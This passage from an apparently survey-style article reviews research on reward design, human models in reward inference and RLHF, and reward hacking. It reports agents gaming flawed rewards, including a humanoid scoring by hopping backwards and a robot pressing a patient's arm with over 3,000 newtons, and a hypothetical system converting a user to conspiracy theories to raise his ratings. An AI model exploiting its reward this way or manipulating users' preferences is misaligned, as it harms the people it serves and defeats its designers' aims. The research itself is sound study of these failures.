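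The river crossing is a bottleneck, Tulli and colleagues' term for a state that every route to the goal passes through. People think bottlenecks are unavoidable, so they don't ask for them. The method collects the bottlenecks from several models the person might hold. If the robot can visit all of them on its way to the goal, it does so without asking. If not, it first asks whether the person wants it to visit the ones it can't reach at all, because it would need those answers eventually and a single "yes" shows that it can't do what the person wants.

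In 8 × 8 grids, the method needed 3.2 questions on average. A method that asked about every candidate needed 11.6 in three of the four environments and also 3.2 in the fourth. A program again answered the questions, and Tulli and colleagues leave studies with people for future work. They assume that people can recognise an unstated wish when asked about it, even if they couldn't have listed it beforehand. This seems plausible for a river crossing, but perhaps less so for one square of a grid.

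### Wrong predictions about reward

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied people who knew the rules of a task but had to predict what behaviour their reward functions would produce. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, which Muslimani and colleagues later used to test the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

Food is in one corner of a small grid and water in another, with walls between some of the squares. The agent has 200 steps. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. It aims to spend as few steps as possible hungry.

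A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, written [a, b, c, d]:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The aim translates directly into [0, 0, 1, 1], and every algorithm in the study could learn from that reward function.

The 30 participants all had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, and 17 were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 worked with a 6 × 6 grid and the other 18 with a 4 × 4 grid. On average they tried 4.1 different reward functions, and 97% of them added rewards or penalties to guide the agent.

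Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward function and checked whether it avoided hunger as well as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1] did. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. In total, 53% of these experts had approved a reward function that failed in at least one layout. Poor learning can't explain the failures, because the researchers calculated the policies instead of relying on the participants' algorithms.

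### Why an agent might never leave the water

One participant, P25, chose [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], explaining that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger.

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance in the 4 × 4 grid. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step. If it walks to the food and arrives before it gets thirsty, it can eat about ten times before it has to walk back:

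9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7

Over 28 steps, this averages about 0.13 per step, less than half of what the agent earns by staying. The sum slightly overstates the trip's reward, because the agent is already thirsty after the last meal and so earns −0.35 for it, not 1.

The agent's chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so on most trips it has to turn back without eating. The best policy is therefore to stand at the water, which earns up to 60 points over 200 steps even though the agent is hungry at every step.

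Lowering the 0.3 to zero wouldn't be enough to fix this. The agent loses 9 points on the thirsty walk back, nearly as much as it gains from the ten meals, and most trips involve a thirsty walk without any meals. Another participant, P5, noticed while working on a reward function that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty also punishes the agent for walking back to the water.

Booth and colleagues found that, like P25, 83% of participants rated how good each state was by itself, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Knox and Stone had seen similarly short-sighted feedback from non-experts. Knowing about the problem didn't always prevent it. Participant P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, yet submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which gives 0.5 for that state. This reward function worked when the food and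 water were in adjacent corners but not when they were in opposite ones.

More time may not help either. In a 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, which drew on reward functions from this experiment, six of the 11 practitioners took longer to choose when they saw only the reward functions, but chose worse than they did with help. One complained that it was hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

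### Treating means as ends

Rating states one at a time can be reasonable. For example, an agent at the water is in a good position because it can now go and eat. The mistake is to put this judgement into the reward function. A state's value, the return the agent can expect from there onwards, already includes the later reward for eating. If the designer also rewards the agent for being in a good position, it may stay there and never go on to eat.

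Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse reward functions that mix the two:

proxy reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β is the degree of confusion between them. Their example has three states: a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth M. From the common state, the agent has only a small chance ε of reaching the stepping stone on each attempt. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which sends it back to the common state.

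Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns

0.01 × (100 − 1) / 1.02 ≈ 0.97

per step on average. Now suppose a designer gives the stepping stone a reward of 1, to encourage the agent. Staying there earns 1 per step, while moving on earns about 0.99, because the agent then spends nearly all its time trying to get back. So it stays, and by the true reward it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. A bonus worth 1% of the goal was enough to cause this.

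Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed amount of confusion, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof covers only one deliberately simple environment, but they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't reach the goal often but can easily stay in a promising state that has little reward of its own. They point to earlier experiments in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where agents with learned reward functions climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung.

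Designers can avoid this problem with potential-based shaping, which marks a state as promising without making it worthwhile to stay there.

### Why trial and error misses the problem

P25 could have discovered the mistake by watching an agent stand at the water. But each new agent in the study trained in one of 12 layouts, chosen at random, so a flawed reward function could look fine because the food happened to be close. The behaviour a designer sees also depends on the learning algorithm.

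Booth and colleagues use the term "reward overfitting" for cases where a reward function outperforms another with one algorithm and its settings, but does worse than it across a wider range of algorithms and settings. To find out how common this is, they trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the task, using different discount factors and learning rates. They scored each reward function by how long its agents went without hunger during training, then compared the rankings between settings. The rank correlations were only 0.04 to 0.12, so a reward function's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another.

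The rankings of reward functions also changed between algorithms. Across four algorithms, correlations between the rankings of 107 reward functions ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], the agent averaged about 28 steps without hunger per episode using one algorithm and about 3 using another.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from chance, since each score averaged only ten training runs. The scores also cover the whole of training, so they measure how quickly agents learn as well as how they behave at the end. A reward function whose optimal policy is correct can still rank low if a particular algorithm learns slowly from it.

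Twenty-two participants had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout. Booth and colleagues judged that 15 of them (68%) had overfitted. For example, P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which averaged about 28 steps without hunger per episode with a standard algorithm, but then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which averaged 0.2.

The 68% figure comes from a loose test. A participant counts as overfitting if any reward function they rejected did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. An advantage of four steps out of 200 per episode was enough. The test also leaves out how the reward functions performed with the participant's own algorithm. The figure therefore shows that many final choices were fragile, but not that participants had fitted them to the algorithm they used.

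Booth and colleagues suggest that practitioners write one reward function to state the task and, if necessary, a second to help the algorithm learn. Anyone comparing algorithms can then score them all with the first. Having two functions would also have helped P25, whose agent would have scored zero on [0, 0, 1, 1] however much shaped reward it collected.

The study covers one small task, and most participants were students. They had a clear definition of success from the start, which designers often lack. But they had only an hour, and the bonus depended on performance throughout training, which made it reasonable to add rewards that speed up learning. The share of bad reward functions could therefore be higher or lower in real projects. The study does show that people can make these mistakes even when they know a task's rules and have some expertise in reinforcement learning.

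### Automated trial and error

Systems such as Eureka leave the trial and error to a language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such systems on simulated robots. It scored the results with the benchmarks' own measures of success, some of which are human-written reward functions that other researchers have since relied on.

Some of these reward functions have the same fault as P25's. Of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the study's raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning process caused this, the researchers also wrote simple scripts by hand. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and another made it rock in place, and both earned about as much as the trained policies. So the benchmark's reward functions allow a high score without normal walking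 or crawling.

In another test, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

Watching the agent wouldn't reliably reveal such a problem, because force is hard to see in a video. Two of the researchers rated how well the agents had completed their tasks. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on tasks such as pressing a button or opening a drawer, but only 0.36 on tasks that involved helping patients. The ratings came from just two people, and "natural" meant only that the robot did the task as they expected. Even so, most people would object to the force on the patient's arm without needing a larger study.

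### Is there a true reward function?

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude from the two switches that it "no longer makes sense to talk about a true reward function", although calling a reward function wrong seems to imply that there is a right one. The set of expectations, however, is the same in both models.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, keep the idea of a true reward function but define it as a person's preferences over outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. By this definition, the person with the switches has a true reward function, which ranks the safe state above the unsafe one. They are only mistaken about how to reach the safe state. An outcome can be a whole sequence of events, so the definition also covers people who care about what happens along the way.

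A true reward is also useful as a standard for judging results. Booth and colleagues needed the true reward [0, 0, 1, 1] to conclude that 53% of their participants had failed. Marklund and colleagues' claim that an agent on the stepping stone gets the worst possible result likewise depends on a true reward of −1 there. Shi and Knox go further and assume that an advisor has one true set of weights.

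Critics reply that people's preferences may not have this form. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the conditions of Bowling and colleagues rule out goals that a person can't compare or trade against each other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that reward functions are at best approximations of what people prefer. They can't easily express a wish to keep a promise, for example, unless someone carefully designs the features. An approximation can still be good enough to expose an agent that never leaves the water, but there is less reason to trust a claim that a method has found an advisor's exact weights.

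The idea is hardest to defend when the agent can change what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob would rate this at −100 at first, but at +100 once he believes the theories. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him produces a higher total in any run longer than two steps. If the system always uses his initial ratings, converting him can't raise the total, but a Bob who already believes the theories when the system learns his preferences will go on seeing them.

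Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each either allowed influence that people would probably object to or was so cautious that the system often did nothing. In Bob's case, someone has to decide which of his views should count before anyone can check whether a reward function matches them. A more accurate model of the world or a better prediction of what the system will do wouldn't remove the need for that decision.

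## What does the learner assume about its advisor?

Even after someone has decided which of an advisor's views should count, the learner can't observe that view. It observes only the advice and has to infer a reward function that would explain it. To do this, it needs a human model, an assumption about how what an advisor wants leads to the advice they give. If the human model is wrong, the learner can infer the wrong reward function even from sincere and careful advice.

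*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a small grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to the bottom because the top is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes the person considered both rewards will conclude that the bottom one is nearly as good as the top one, or better. The study tested several kinds of irrational behaviour, and the learner inferred rewards much less accurately when it wrongly assumed the person was approximately rational than when it knew how the person was irrational.

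### Advice as a choice

The usual human model is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β × G(c)) / (sum of exp(β × G) over all the options)

where G is the return of the behaviour an option stands for and β measures how reliably the person chooses. Suppose three options have returns of 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1, the person chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. At β = 3, they choose the best one 95% of the time, and at β = 0 they choose at random. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

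*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extended the formula to many other kinds of advice. It treats each piece of advice as a choice from a set of options and uses a "grounding function" to translate each option into robot behaviour.

| Advice | Options | What the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two trajectories | The two trajectories | Themselves |
| "Do not go over the water" | Everything the advisor might have said | A random choice among the trajectories that fit the words |
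| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | Stopping where it is, or finishing what it was doing |
| Praise or punishment | Praise or punishment | What the robot did, or what the advisor expected |
| Writing a reward function | All the reward functions the advisor might have written | The behaviour each one leads to |

The learner then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each reward function. If someone switches the robot off, for example, the learner raises the probability of reward functions that rank stopping above carrying on. It can combine this evidence with comparisons and instructions because the same formula applies to all three. But the learner needs information about what people base their choices on, which options they had, and whether they were trying to teach.

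### Comparing rewards or decisions

In the first section's grid, every move has a reward of −1, so a clip of three moves towards the goal has the same partial return (total reward within the clip) as a clip of three moves away from it. A learner that assumes people compare partial returns therefore expects them to choose each clip equally often.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examined what happens if people respond to regret instead. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip is

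regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

where V\* is the highest return available from a state. If both clips start ten moves from the goal, the clip towards it has a regret of −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0, and the clip away from it has a regret of −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6. If regret replaces partial return in the Bradley–Terry formula, people should pick the first clip 99.8% of the time.

Learners usually look for a number for each step such that the sums over the clips explain people's choices. If people respond to regret, those numbers approximate the optimal advantage function and not the reward function:

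A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

This is like the advantage in COACH, but it compares an action with the best behaviour instead of the agent's usual behaviour. In the grid, it is 0 for a step towards the goal, −1 for standing still and −2 for a step away. The true reward is −1 in all three cases.

If the learner recovers these numbers exactly, treating them as rewards is harmless. They equal the true reward plus potential-based shaping with V\* as the potential, so the best policies stay the same. The agent also needs no further training, because it can take the action with the highest number.

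However, adding a constant to every step's number doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total. If the learner happens to add 1.5, a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step back loses 0.5. The agent can then earn 1 each time it steps back and forward again, so it will never finish. If the learner adds −5, every step loses at least 5, so the agent may take the nearest exit even if it is a bad one. An agent that simply takes the action with the highest number has neither problem.

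Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by letting clips continue after the task had ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This gave the learner a fixed point of comparison and moved the highest number in each state closer to 0.

They then compared the two ways of using the learned numbers in 1,080 runs on small grids, with simulated preferences based on regret. Performance differed in only 75 runs. Of these, 73 fitted a rule: an agent that treats the numbers as rewards avoids finishing if some loop has a positive total, and tries to finish if every loop has a negative total. This helped or hurt performance depending on whether the agent should have finished.

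This may explain why learners have often worked well with an inaccurate human model. Knox and colleagues apply the same explanation to chatbots. Developers commonly trained them to give the answer with the highest learned score, without adding up scores over a conversation. This is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, but it is correct if they are advantages. Developers who wanted to add up the scores would have to consider which of the two they are.

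Assumptions about the advisor also matter when researchers simulate one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) bases its simulated preferences on the change in expected return, because preferences based on partial return don't match human judgements. The change in expected return is equivalent to regret when the outcomes of actions are certain.

### Options the advisor didn't consider

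*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper packet with more peanuts was on the shelf, but the shopper didn't notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Suppose the robot starts by assigning equal probability to the shopper preferring the flashy packet and preferring the cheap one, and the preferred packet's return is higher by 1 in either case. At β = 2, seeing the shopper buy the flashy packet raises the probability that they prefer it from 50% to 88%. If the robot were told that the shopper had seen only that packet, the probability would stay at 50%, because the shopper would have bought it whichever packet they preferred.

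Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grids containing lava. The simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and the robot made a wrong assumption about which routes were available. The table shows how much return the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. A negative number means the mistake helped.

| Routes the robot assumed were available | Could the person choose the best route? | Average return lost |
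|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some wrongly included | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some wrongly included | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would choose the same option from either set, and if the case with the real and assumed sets swapped is equally likely.

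In one case from the last row, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that the alternatives were shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava, the opposite of the truth. Such cases were rare, and the median loss was zero in every row. A few extreme results, the largest being 24.7, account for much of the average of 2.06.

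The researchers suggest that robots should err towards assuming an advisor had too many options rather than too few. This wouldn't help the shopper, whose robot had already counted a packet they never saw among their options. A safer approach is to show advisors the options, as systems that ask for comparisons do. Instructions are riskier because someone who says "take the bridge" may not know about the tunnel.

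### Acting or teaching

People may also behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls a person literal if they simply do the task well, and pedagogic if they choose actions that teach the robot what they want. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass, and it considers both answers equally likely. If grass is allowed, a literal person walks on either surface half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to make the point. The robot then sees the person walk on the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed to

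0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3

A pedagogic robot assumes the person is trying to teach it, so it becomes certain of its conclusion. If the person wasn't trying to teach, the robot had little evidence for that conclusion. A literal robot doesn't assume the person is teaching. When the person is, it makes the milder mistake of remaining too doubtful.

Milli and Dragan prove that whenever the person and robot share a goal, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. Their proof compares both pairs with a literal robot and a literal person. A literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because the pedagogic person's teaching is meant to help it. When the person is literal, a literal robot does at least as well as a pedagogic one, because a robot does best when its assumption about the person is right.

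They also used recordings of 60 people crossing grids with coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. The researchers who made the recordings had told some participants that a learner would watch them. The literal robot inferred the penalties more accurately than the pedagogic robot from both groups' recordings, although the difference was not statistically significant for the group that was trying to teach.

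One reason is that people differ in how they teach. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one.

A more accurate model of people's actions did not help the pedagogic robot. Milli and Dragan show that better predictions can even lead to worse inferences. Suppose three advisors want A and six want B, and a third of each group makes a vague remark. An accurate model expects both groups to be vague equally often, so a learner that starts by assuming A and B are equally common learns nothing from the remark. With a less accurate model that expects B's supporters to be vague twice as often as A's, the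 learner will lean towards B, which is what two of the three vague advisors want.

This example depends on the learner's wrong starting assumption. If the learner had known that B was twice as common, the accurate model would have made better inferences too.

These results come from demonstrations, but advice is more clearly meant to teach. In Sumers and colleagues' chat game, the learner that inferred meaning from what people left unsaid scored higher than the literal one. Whether it is safer to interpret people literally probably depends on how consistently they teach.

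### How much does a small mistake matter?

Every human model is somewhat wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward, but only under conditions they consider unlikely.

Their worst case applies to any task with continuous actions, such as steering by any angle. For any human model and any set of recorded actions, they construct an imaginary person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person behaves as the model predicts, except that he or she far too often chooses actions in tiny ranges around the recorded ones. A real person is unlikely to be biased towards exactly the actions that someone happened to record.

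Under milder conditions, the error has a limit:

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the person's action probabilities are from the model's, and c measures how sharply the fit to the person's actions worsens as the reward's parameters move away from their best values. If c is 1 and the average divergence is 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04, so the error is at most 0.2. Halving the error limit to 0.1 with the same c requires reducing the average divergence to a quarter, or 0.005.

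With plenty of data, this holds because the divergence is how far the model's fit at the true reward falls short of the best possible fit. Moving to a wrong reward can't improve the fit by more than that, and c limits how far the learner can move for a given improvement.

The bound requires that only one set of parameters fits the person's behaviour best. It also requires, roughly, that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further doesn't make the action more attractive again. Even simple tasks can break this second condition. Hong and colleagues found a case in a 3 × 3 grid where moving up was best when a reward was between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

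The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a landing pad off to one side. As the researchers changed their model of a human player from near-perfect to more like these players, the error in the inferred reward fell. The result is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

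Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which mistakes in the learner's model of the human are harmless given unlimited demonstrations. They analysed three standard human models, one of which, causal entropy maximisation, assumes that people value unpredictability as well as reward.

| Assumed model | Mistakes that leave the best policies correct | Mistakes that leave the ranking of all policies correct |
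|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | None | Can't recover the ranking even without a mistake |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong β |
| Causal entropy maximisation | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on unpredictability |

None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 in ten steps. They take the 1, because the later reward is worth only 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.7 to them. A learner that assumes the person acts optimally with γ = 0.99 will infer that the later reward is no more than 1/0.99¹⁰ ≈ 1.1, just over half its true size. The models are also not robust to wrong assumptions about how the environment works.

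This is a strict test, since a single misplaced policy counts as failure. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give a similar ranking. But in their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they measure the size of the error and conclude that a very mild mistake in the model of the human can cause a very large error in the reward.

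The two groups of researchers reach different conclusions partly because they allow for different reward functions. A learner that estimates a few weights and has enough data to determine them is closer to the conditions of Hong and colleagues, while a neural network that can represent almost any reward function is closer to those of Skalse and Abate.

### When several reward functions fit

Even with a correct model of the human advisor, the learner may not be able to tell which reward function is right, because several can fit all the advice. Researchers call this partial identifiability. It does no harm if the reward functions lead to the same behaviour, but they may lead to different behaviour when the environment changes.

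In the grid, for example, one reward function gives −1 for every move. Another uses the optimal advantages, so a step towards the goal earns 0 and a step away earns −2. Both lead to the shortest route and assign the same regret to every clip, so regret-based comparisons in this grid can't distinguish them.

Suppose someone builds a wall between the agent and the goal. Under the first reward function, the agent walks round it. Under the second, stepping forward still earns 0 even though the agent no longer moves, because the learner assigned that reward to the action rather than its result. Going round earns −2 at most, so the agent pushes against the wall forever.

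Skalse and Abate show that none of the three standard models can guarantee the right behaviour if the environment's rules or the discount factor changes, even when the model is correct and the demonstrations are unlimited. Changing the starting position does not cause this problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which reward functions each model cannot rule out.

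Advice from more than one environment can narrow down the possible reward functions. In the example, one comparison between pushing against the wall and walking round it would favour the first reward function. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies this idea with the framework of Jeon and colleagues, choosing environments and kinds of advice that rule out as many reward functions as possible. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot works out which parts of the reward the teaching left unclear, then asks for comparisons about those parts.

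### Learning the advisor's biases

One way to improve the human model is to learn it from the same data as the reward. This is difficult because a strange choice can result from a strange goal or from a mistake. A driver who takes the longer road may like the view or may have misjudged the distance, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Shah and others tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of them.

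In some of the simulations in *Human irrationality*, however, a learner that knew how a person was irrational inferred the reward better than it would have from a perfect demonstrator. Someone with a known bias may reveal more about how much each reward is worth to them, because a perfect demonstrator makes the same choice for many different rewards.

Biases can also change. Someone new to a task gets better at it, so their early choices may reflect what they want less accurately than later ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumed that people behave in a fixed way, and develops methods for inferring what a person wants while they are still learning.

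Designers can also test how much a wrong assumption would matter. *MAVRL* (2026), which presents a method for learning from several kinds of feedback, tests this with simulated people who choose between clips almost at random (β = 0.01) while the learner assumes they are reliable (β = 5).

### Training people to fit the model

The alternative is to change how people give advice. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants the rewards in a delivery game and asked them to compare pairs of routes. They tried to get some people to compare partial returns and others to compare regret. In one experiment, they displayed the relevant number beside each route. In others, they taught people to calculate it or changed only the question. They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage comparisons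 of partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage comparisons of regret.

The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the intended rule, without and with each change.

| Change | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training in the same game | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
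| Changing the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Without any influence, people's choices matched regret better than partial return in all four experiments, which supports Knox and colleagues' argument. This left less room for training to improve the match with regret. People who had learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new game found it harder to concentrate, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect they were tired.

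Displaying the numbers isn't possible in practice, because it requires knowing the reward function that the learner is trying to find. Training and rewording the question are more practical, but each group in those experiments had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests also treated the hundreds of choices as independent, although choices by the same person are likely to be similar, so the results are less certain than the reported p-values suggest.

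A better match did not always produce a better reward function. Training people to compare regret led to near-optimal agents more often. Training them to compare partial returns in the same game made the results worse, even though it improved the match by over 20 percentage points. The likely cause is that comparisons between equally long clips don't determine the constant that can be added to the reward at every step. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which only one route reached the destination.

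People also agreed less often with the partial return rule than with the regret rule. Those who had learned the partial return rule rated how often they agreed that the route with the higher partial return was better, and their average was 4.2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average for the regret rule was 6.3. Training advisors to follow a rule they often disagree with makes their answers easier for the learner to interpret, but the answers then reflect less of their own judgement about which route is better.

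## How much harm does a gap do once an agent optimises the reward?

Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 10. A learned reward function is exactly right on 999 of every 1,000 recorded steps, but it gives the remaining step a reward of 100 when the true reward is 0. Its average error is only 0.1, so it would pass most tests. But an agent that maximises the learned reward will repeat that step almost all the time if it can, and its average true reward will be close to 0, the lowest possible.

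The proxy reward is the function the agent optimises, and the true reward represents what the advisor wants. Researchers call it reward hacking when the agent earns a high return under the proxy reward by behaving in a way that does badly under the true reward.

### What a low average error guarantees

Let ε be the average size of the reward function's error on the recorded data, and suppose a policy takes no step more than C times as often as it occurs in the data. The error in the policy's average reward is then at most Cε. For the agent that repeats the faulty step, C is 1,000 and ε is 0.1, so the bound is 100, which is the full error on that step.

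The agent may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one, so

regret ≤ 2Cε

where regret is the true average reward it loses by not following the best policy. Here the limit is 200, which is useless when rewards only go up to 10. To guarantee a regret of at most 1, the average error would have to be 0.0005 or less.

A low enough error therefore guarantees low regret, as long as the data include every step the agent might take. But no single error threshold works for every dataset, because C can be larger when some steps are rarer in the data. A reward function has an error–regret mismatch when its error on its data is low but optimising it leads to high regret.

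Keeping the agent close to the behaviour in the data limits C. If no step may become more than twice as common as it is in the data, the value that the example's reward function gives any permitted policy is off by at most 0.2. But the agent's policy is then compared only with other permitted policies, and if the data show mostly poor behaviour, all of them may be poor.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well test results predict what happens after optimisation. They trained ten reward models for a chatbot, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies. The test score was accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a proxy ranked correctly. Like TAC, accuracy does not depend on which pairs are wrong.

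A proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the final result when the chatbot wrote several answers and the proxy picked the best. The correlation was 0.61 with reinforcement learning, which optimises harder. Proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. For reinforcement learning, the most informative test pairs compared a top answer with a middling one, probably because the chatbot soon stops producing poor answers during training.

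These proxies contained random labelling mistakes. If an advisor consistently misjudges one kind of behaviour, the agent has a more reliable fault to exploit, so accuracy may predict even less. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models such a fault as a feature that earns reward without making an answer more acceptable. In one of its examples, the reward looks predictive in training, but optimising it lowers the share of acceptable answers.

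### Is any proxy completely safe?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, so a change of policy that raises the return under one function may leave the return under the other unchanged but can never lower it.

In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean and earns a fixed reward for each.

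| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Pair ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

Leaving out the kitchen is safe in the top row because cleaning the kitchen is never worth more than cleaning the attic or a bedroom. This changes once the robot may act at random. Suppose it cleans the whole house one day in six and does nothing on the other days. It earns an average of 0.5 under the true reward and about 0.33 under the proxy. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy, so the two functions rank these policies in opposite orders.

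The same argument works in general. If two reward functions are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same return, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Mixing the best with the worst in different proportions produces every return in between, so under each function some mixture has the same return as any given policy. If the two functions give different mixtures for a policy, a mixture halfway between them is better than the policy under one function and worse under the other. Unhackability rules this out, so the mixtures must always be the same, and the two functions therefore rank all policies identically.

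Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that have fixed action probabilities in each state. Over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward or one of the two is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because small changes in probability still produce a continuous range of policies. For a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some proxy is always unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

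A proxy can be hackable even if an agent trained on it would do no harm. In the kitchen example, an agent trained on the proxy would never look for the policy that the proxy underrates. It would clean the attic and the bedroom, which gives at least 2 of the 3 available points. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition of hackability as arguably too strict. It shows that a learned reward function almost never comes with an absolute guarantee, but it doesn't measure how much could go wrong.

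### What happened as agents became more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test. They wrote nine proxies for four simulated tasks, with three kinds of error:

- **Misweighting** gives the right aims the wrong weights, such as caring too little about acceleration.
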